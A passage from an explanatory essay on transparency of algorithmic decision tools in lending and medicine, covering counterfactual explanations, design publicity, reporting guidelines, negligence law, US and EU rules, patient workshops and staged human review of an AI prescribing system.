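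| Aisha | A bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. | She needs to see the record, which she can compare with her own figures. |

A counterfactual is only part of what Behm and Yaojun need, and Aisha doesn't need one, because the bank could find its error by asking her to confirm its records. A counterfactual would expose the error only if it mentioned her debts.

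Many counterfactuals are also true, and the organisation that made the decision can choose which to disclose. It might tell Behm that a doctorate would have got him the job, which doesn't help him. Testing for every suspected influence takes many queries, because some characteristics matter only in combination. A Black woman might find that neither being white nor being a man would have got her an interview, but that being a white man would have. With *n* suspect characteristics and one alternative to each, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, or 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

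The article therefore proposes letting people put their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who understands the law, the statistics and the field. It would limit the number of questions, because unlimited questions might let someone reconstruct the model or extract private information from it. Case workers cost money, and applicants who learn how a model works can game it. But letting people ask their own questions makes it harder for the organisation to show them only harmless answers.

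This proposal conflicts with the claim that justifiability serves every purpose of transparency. Defenders of that claim discuss Sam, a Black man with a credit score of 680 whose bank refuses him a loan. The second model's explanation is that his score is below 720, which is a reasonable standard. Yet the bank typically refuses similar white applicants only below about 660, which would also be reasonable if it applied to everyone. The banker who approves each recommendation sees a sensible reason every time and never notices the bias.

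The defenders reply that an explanation of one decision wouldn't prove unfairness either, and that regular audits should check whether the bank's stated reasons are consistent across applicants. They hold that Sam can challenge the refusal because the bank's reasons for similar applicants contradict one another, but not merely because the algorithm used his race. They also think justifiability would help him plan. He can't change his race, but he can maintain a good credit score, and a banker who examines the reasons should respond to that.

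Audits are the right tool for a regulator, but Sam can't see other applicants' files. He could discover from his own case that he would have received the loan if he had been white. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* treats a fact like this as enough to demand a review, much as evidence of a bribe would interest an appeal court. The two positions are compatible if the counterfactual justifies a review, and the inconsistent thresholds found in that review justify reversing the refusal. But to learn the counterfactual, Sam needs some access to what the model depends on, so justifiability alone doesn't serve him as well as its defenders suppose.

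The article deals with fully automated decisions, whereas Sam's bank has a banker who can overrule the algorithm. That difference would matter if the banker examined each application independently. But the banker in the example accepts whatever sounds reasonable, so Sam needs the review as much as someone facing a fully automated decision.

Dave could ask a similar question. If he found that the tool would have recommended chemotherapy to an otherwise identical patient from another ethnic group, he would have good grounds to ask Susan to look again. She might then notice the information about food in his notes, and they could keep the recommendation for a reason they both understand.

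## Openness about how a tool was built, tested and checked

Sam's bank could give every applicant a sensible reason for its decision and still hold Black applicants to a higher standard than white ones. To detect this, an auditor would need the bank's decisions about many applicants, the versions of the model it used and the results of its tests. Similarly, a hospital cannot check a developer's claims about a sepsis tool by looking at a single output.

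Process transparency is access to evidence of how people designed, built, tested, deployed and monitored a tool. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), a guide for project teams, separates justifying that process from explaining an outcome.

A tool can have an open history and an opaque model, or the reverse. Suppose a hospital uses a points card for sepsis. Any nurse can see that it gives two points for a fever, but nobody knows who wrote it, which patients the points came from, or whether anyone has compared its predicted risks with what happened to patients. Suppose also that the developer of a neural network for X-rays publishes its choice of label, the source of its images, its test plan and every failure it found. Nobody can follow how the network classifies an image, but if the tests went well, a doctor has better grounds for believing its output than the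 card's. The hospital can, however, test the card on past patients without anyone's permission, while it needs the developer's cooperation to test the network.

### Design publicity

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, propose giving the public what it needs to judge whether decisions made with an algorithm are justified. They call this design publicity and divide it into four parts. In their main example, a stadium's owners consider using face recognition to keep terrorists out.

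| Part | What it discloses | At the stadium |
|---|---|---|
| Value transparency | The goals, and why they are worth pursuing | Prevent an attack, treat visitors fairly and avoid disrupting matches |
| Translation transparency | How the developer turned the goals into something measurable | A missed terrorist and a wrongly blocked fan count as equally bad, and fairness means equal error rates across race and gender groups |
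| Performance transparency | How well the system meets the goals, and how anyone knows | Accuracy, error rates for each group, and the data and conditions of the test |
| Consistency transparency | Proof that everyone faces the same rule | Evidence that staff apply the system to every visitor, and notice of any retraining |

The stadium's translation of its goals makes a serious mistake by treating a missed terrorist and a wrongly stopped fan as equally bad. Under that rule, the best system is the one that makes the fewest errors. Suppose one visitor in 50,000 is a terrorist. A system that stops nobody makes one error, while a system that catches the terrorist and wrongly stops 50 fans makes 50. The vendor's rule therefore favours the first system, which is useless. Anyone who reads the rule can find this flaw without knowing how the network recognises a face.

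Loi and colleagues think that explanations of single decisions can mislead the public in two ways. An explanation might never mention race, even though the model discriminates through postcodes. Or it might show that an applicant of another race would have got the loan, when the developer had included race to make the error rates more equal. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the developer was trying to do and how the decisions turned out across many applicants. That is a good reason to use Sam's counterfactual to start a review, but not to decide its outcome.

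Loi and colleagues also argue, more ambitiously, that if an algorithm's design is justified and people apply it consistently, all the resulting decisions are justified, including those based on wrong predictions. This resembles John Rawls's view that people's shares of goods are just if they result from just institutions. Their claim is plausible when a bank refuses someone who would have repaid the loan and nobody could have known this. It is much less plausible for Aisha, whose bank had the wrong figure for her debts and could have found the error by asking her. The argument also justifies only decisions, not beliefs, so even a perfectly fair lending procedure gives the bank no reason to believe that a particular applicant will default.

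A hospital can let nurses ignore an alert, for example when someone has mistyped the temperature, and still treat patients alike, provided that any nurse can do so for any patient and records a good reason. Under this policy, the hospital has to keep a record of the overrides as well as the alerts. In the violation of consistency that Loi and colleagues describe, by contrast, a hospital allocates a scarce treatment at random, but the person in charge arbitrarily bypasses the software for the head physician's son.

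### Reasons for the developer's choices

Some philosophers want regulators to receive the developer's reasons along with a description of what it did. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Different choices about data, training and testing produce tools that behave differently.
2. Technical considerations alone rarely determine which choice is best.
3. Developers therefore rely on values. Some are ethical, such as including poorer patients, and others are technical, such as having clean data.
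4. A regulator who sees only a list of choices cannot judge whether they suit the tool's purpose.

Suppose clinics in poor districts keep scanned paper records with many gaps. A developer who excludes these records gets cleaner data and perhaps a higher AUC, but doesn't train the model on those clinics' patients. The developer might report only excluding records with more than 20% of values missing. If the developer also explained the trade-off, staff at a hospital in a poor district would know that the developer had left out patients like theirs to get cleaner data.

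Developers can invent good reasons for their choices after making them. A developer who tried twelve definitions of sepsis and kept the one with the highest AUC could still write a plausible medical rationale for it. A plan dated before the analysis and a list of the alternatives the developer tried would expose this. Even honest reasons don't show that a tool works, but they help a hospital decide what to test.

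### What an outsider needs in order to test a claim

Medical researchers have standard lists of what to report about a prediction model. The first, TRIPOD, came out in 2015 and has 22 items. According to the *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)*, many reviews had found that published studies often left out key details, such as the target population and the content of the model itself. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updated the list to cover machine learning. It now has 27 items, including fairness and whether the researchers share their data and code.

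Developers can report a bad study fully and faithfully, so readers also need a way to judge its quality, such as PROBAST+AI. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* describes its 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The questions cover the patients and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. For instance, reviewers check whether the predictors would be available when staff use the model and whether information could have leaked into the test, according to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* explains that a high risk of bias in one area is enough to make the overall risk high, a sensible rule because a large sample can't compensate for a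 bad label.

Reviewers can apply such a tool only if the developer has reported enough. Leslie (2020), in *Tackling COVID-19 through responsible AI innovation*, discusses a review in which Wynants and colleagues found 31 early COVID-19 prediction models to be at high risk of bias, partly because of poor reporting. The 12 studies of CT scans did not clearly explain how the researchers had prepared the images. *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods* adds that incomplete reporting prevents other researchers from validating a model independently.

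*Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* omits a full PROBAST+AI assessment because many of the studies it reviewed predated that tool and didn't report details such as safeguards against leakage. The reviewers feared that the ratings would mostly reflect missing information rather than demonstrated bias. Missing information doesn't prove bias, but a hospital choosing a tool can't assume that an unreported safeguard exists.

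For the sepsis tool, a useful record would let outsiders test each of the developer's claims:

| Claim | What the record must contain | How someone could test it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool predicts sepsis. | The exact definition of the label and the patients it leaves out | Specialists reread a sample of patients' notes. |
| It catches 60% of cases. | The test patients, dates, exclusions and threshold, and which predictions count | An independent team repeats the calculation. |
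| It warns staff before they act. | Every input and the time at which it becomes available | Researchers discard predictions made after the first order for treatment. |
| A score of 14% means a 14% risk. | The model itself, or a way to run it | The hospital compares scores with outcomes among its own patients. |
| It works for all groups of patients. | Results and numbers of cases for each group, and a list of groups that nobody tested | A regulator pools results from several hospitals. |
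| Alerts help patients. | The trial's plan, the staffing of its wards and what staff did after alerts | A hospital with different staffing runs its own trial. |
| The hospital has the version that passed. | The date and content of every update | The hospital repeats its tests after each update. |

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) notes that developers sometimes defend limited transparency on grounds of safety, security or privacy. Patients' records are confidential, and a company may have a legitimate interest in keeping its code secret. These reasons justify restricting who sees the material, but not withholding it from everyone. A regulator can inspect it in confidence, and a hospital can run a model on its own patients without seeing the weights. The public must then trust the inspectors, who should therefore publish what they checked and what they found.

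### Who should do the checking

A nurse on a night shift can't reread patients' notes or repeat a validation study. Theunissen and Browning (2022) argue in *Putting explainable AI in context* that clinicians need an *institutional explanation*. This covers what the developers wanted the tool to achieve, how they worked with clinicians, which values shaped the design, how they tested the tool in real clinics and how they will keep checking it.

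Theunissen and Browning borrow an argument from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. A patient who signs a consent form before surgery trusts the long training, licensing and peer oversight behind the surgeon, not the form itself. Without that trust, the form would not reassure her. They think accuracy scores and post-hoc explanations likewise help only clinicians who already have good grounds to trust the institution that supplies the tool.

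Those grounds can stop holding as conditions change. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals began using an Epic model to predict which patients would rapidly deteriorate, although nobody had independently tested it. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible at the time because the alternatives were hearsay and studies that no one had properly reviewed. Eight months later, the virus and the patients had changed and doctors knew far more about treatment, so the hospitals could no longer justify using the model without an independent test. An institutional explanation should therefore state when the tool's next audit is due.

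A report on a tool should also state whom the tests left out. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. Researchers had tested them mainly on white people. A 2020 study found that the devices often overestimated oxygen in patients with darker skin, which made these patients look less ill than they were.

Theunissen and Browning also describe a friend whose cancer had gone after gruelling chemotherapy. Her medical team pressed her to have another round because a model predicted that this would make the cancer less likely to return. They could not tell her how the model had been trained, which cancers it was most reliable for or when it was last evaluated. All three questions are about the model's history, so her team could have answered them without understanding how it computes its predictions.

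A weakness of the proposal is that the developer writes the explanation about itself. A company with a poor product can describe its values and its meetings with clinicians at length. An institutional explanation supports reliance on a tool only if its claims are specific enough to test and someone independent, such as the certifiers Schmidt and Blatt propose, has tested them.

Regulators, hospitals and nurses can then divide the work. A regulator or certifier can examine confidential data and compare hospitals, and a hospital can test the tool on its own patients and watch how its staff use it. The nurse needs a way to report problems and a short summary of the tool's intended patients, known limits and last audit date. She is still the best person to notice a wrong temperature or a patient who differs from those the developer had in mind.

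### Whether a doctor can be negligent for ignoring a tool

If a tool is more accurate than the average doctor, a patient who is harmed because her doctor ignored it might sue. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) considers how English law should treat such a claim. Under the *Bolam* test of 1957, doctors are not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did. The *Bolitho* case of 1997 made clear that this opinion must also have a logical basis.

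Berz's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The law expects a doctor to act reasonably on what she can grasp at the time.
2. A tool's average accuracy doesn't tell her how likely it is to be wrong about this patient, or whether it is better than she is.
3. Regulatory approval does not fill this gap, because standards for validating AI are less developed than those for drugs.
4. Accuracy alone therefore cannot create a duty to use the tool.
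5. A duty can arise once regulators have approved the tool, a body such as NICE, which issues guidance for the National Health Service, has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information about its scope, data and limits.

Once these conditions hold, a doctor who declines to use the tool has to explain why. She might show that her patient was unlike the patients it was designed for, but unease alone would not be enough.

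The second premise cannot support the conclusion by itself. Drug trials also report averages, yet a doctor can be negligent for withholding a proven drug. Her duty to prescribe it depends on good evidence that it helps patients of a certain kind, and on a competent institution having assessed that evidence. Berz asks for the equivalent for AI. On this view, a trial in which patients did better with the tool should count for more than any accuracy figure.

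Berz adds that a doctor can have a duty to *follow* a particular output only if she can understand, in clinical terms, why the tool produced it, perhaps with the help of LIME, SHAP or a heat map. This condition is harder to defend, since such methods can misdescribe the model and often fail to protect doctors from its errors. Berz also suggests that the screen could show how uncertain the estimate is and whether the patient falls outside the range of the training data. This is a better idea, because a doctor could use the information to decide when to doubt an output, even if nobody could explain it.

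The law may also affect what developers choose to find out. Berz argues that a doctor may have to warn patients if a tool is known to work less well for their group, but may have no such duty if nobody has tested the tool on that group. A developer could then spare its customers awkward warnings by not testing. But Berz also says that relying on a tool for an untested group could itself be negligent, and that a court may draw adverse inferences against a party that failed to keep or disclose records under its control. Both risks reduce the incentive to avoid testing.

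### Rules in the United States and the European Union

#### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains which software qualifies. According to the law firm Covington's summary, the software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, it must display or analyse medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

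The FDA holds that software for time-critical decisions may not allow clinicians to check its recommendations. A sepsis alert would therefore probably count as a device, while a program that suggests a drug and cites the relevant guideline might be exempt. The FDA can regulate an opaque tool as a device if clinicians can't check its recommendations, but this doesn't make the tool illegal. As an epistemic standard, the rule requires that either the clinician can check the recommendation or a regulator oversees the tool, which is a reasonable way to divide the work.

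One gap in the rule is that it concerns what the software is intended to let professionals do, while clinicians often follow wrong advice that they could have checked. Covington also points out that the guidance does not mention AI, and that the FDA wants recommendations to rest on "well-understood and accepted sources" without addressing tools that use proprietary algorithms or new kinds of data. A language model might cite a guideline that played no part in producing its answer. That may not matter if the doctor reads the guideline and finds that it supports the recommendation, but it is a serious problem if she only sees that there is a citation.

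The FDA's 2022 guidance required tools to give a list of options rather than a single recommendation. The agency now intends not to enforce this where only one option is clinically appropriate, but it hasn't defined when that is the case. A doctor who sees one recommendation may not know whether the developer found no reasonable alternative or left one out.

#### The proposal to drop model cards

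Since the start of 2025, another American rule has required vendors of certified health software to supply a "model card" for AI tools, with details such as the training data and how the vendor maintains the tool. In December 2025, the main federal health IT agency, ASTP/ONC, proposed removing this requirement. According to Healthcare Dive (2025), the agency had found no public evidence that the cards had improved patient care, for example by leading hospitals to drop untested algorithms or to test tools on local data. It also thought that transparency about design and testing "may not have the savings and benefits we anticipated", and it wanted to reduce developers' costs.

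ASTP/ONC's fact sheet *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* presents the change as a proposed rule. Ending the requirement would take a final rule.

A critic can answer that the cards had been compulsory for less than a year, so the lack of published evidence doesn't show much. Hospitals also have little reason to publish that they rejected a tool after reading its card. The agency is right that a card achieves nothing unless someone reads it and acts on it, but it could have studied whether hospitals did so, and removing the cards would make such a study harder. A large hospital could still demand the same information in its contract with a vendor, but a small one might not have the bargaining power.

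#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes medical AI as high-risk if the device needs an outside conformity assessment. Berz explains that Article 11 requires the developer to prepare technical documentation for regulators, covering the system's general logic, its algorithms and the key design decisions. Article 13 requires instructions that enable the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to interpret its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people, such as clinicians, oversee the system. They must be able to disregard its output and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Berz worries that the Act's transparency rules often leave out clinicians.

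Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in certain decisions about them. It covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and emergency triage but not medical devices in general. If Sam's bank were in the EU, he could probably demand an explanation, but a patient given a sepsis score usually could not.

When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set August 2027 as the start date for the high-risk duties for medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, the duties do not yet bind medical device developers in December 2026.

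### What patients and staff ask for

Experts and regulators wrote most of these rules. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, instead asked people at Geneva University Hospitals what they would want to know. They held six workshops with health professionals, patients, carers, students and other staff, and 20 to 29 people attended each one. At the start, 13 of 29 participants had never encountered the idea of AI transparency.

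In one workshop, participants sorted possible requirements by importance:

| Requirement | Participants who called it essential |
|---|---|
| Being able to ask for a human to review an automated decision | 84% |
| An explanation of the factors that determined the output | 68% |
| Documentation of the training data | 68% |
| A statement of the model's confidence | 68% |
| Information about environmental impact | 4% |

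The participants' first priority was a person who could look at the case again. After that, they valued a record of the training data as highly as an explanation of the output.

They also rated how much transparency they would need before accepting five uses of AI. The average ranged from about 6.5 out of 10 for a public information chatbot to more than 7.7 for a tool that recommends treatment. They considered triage the riskiest use, but wanted more transparency for treatment recommendations than for triage. A briefing of up to 20 minutes on what explanation methods can and can't do changed the averages by no more than 0.25 points. Bjelogrlic and colleagues say this suggests that teaching people about AI can't replace transparent tools, though they accept that a longer course might have had more effect.

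Participants in the last workshop accepted 79 of 151 concrete proposals without changes and rejected only two. One of the rejected proposals was to record the AI's involvement in the prescription or care plan. Hospitals should be cautious about following that preference, because auditors need to know which prescriptions involved AI to check whether those turned out worse.

The participants were volunteers at a single hospital, and Bjelogrlic and colleagues offer their method, not their figures, for others to reuse. The ratings are also stated preferences. They can help a hospital decide what to tell people, but they don't show which information would help anyone distinguish a good output from a bad one.

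### Checking a tool in stages

A regulator can also introduce a tool gradually and reduce checks as evidence builds up. Suppose a state lets an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the prescriptions after the system issues them, and then they check only a weekly sample.

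Suppose the physicians find no errors. If the system's true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that we can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 100 patients without an error, the true error rate could still be about 3%, or one patient in 33. After 500, it could still be about 0.6%, or one in 167. The state might reasonably accept a 0.6% rate for mild skin treatments, but 500 cases without an error would be far too few for a drug that could kill one patient in 167.

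The calculation assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they noticed only half, a clean record over 500 patients could not rule out an error rate of about 1.2%. Reviewers could easily miss errors, because a physician who sees the system's choice first may be inclined to agree with it. The state could test for this by having some physicians choose a treatment before they see the system's choice. Reviewers also can't see harms that appear later, such as a severe skin reaction, unless someone follows up with the patients.

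A good overall record may be weak evidence of how well a system works for a small group. Some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy. If 25 of the 500 patients were pregnant and the system made no mistakes with them, its error rate for pregnant patients could still be as high as 11%.

The weekly sample, by contrast, is meant to detect changes after the first 500 patients. Suppose physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and an update raises the error rate to 1%. They would have only an 18% chance of seeing an error in any given week, and on average would take more than five weeks to find the first. Reviewing every prescription for a while after each update would catch such a problem sooner. To judge whether the state was right to loosen the checks, outsiders would need the state or the system's developer to publish how many prescriptions physicians changed, why they changed them, and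 which version of the system wrote each one.
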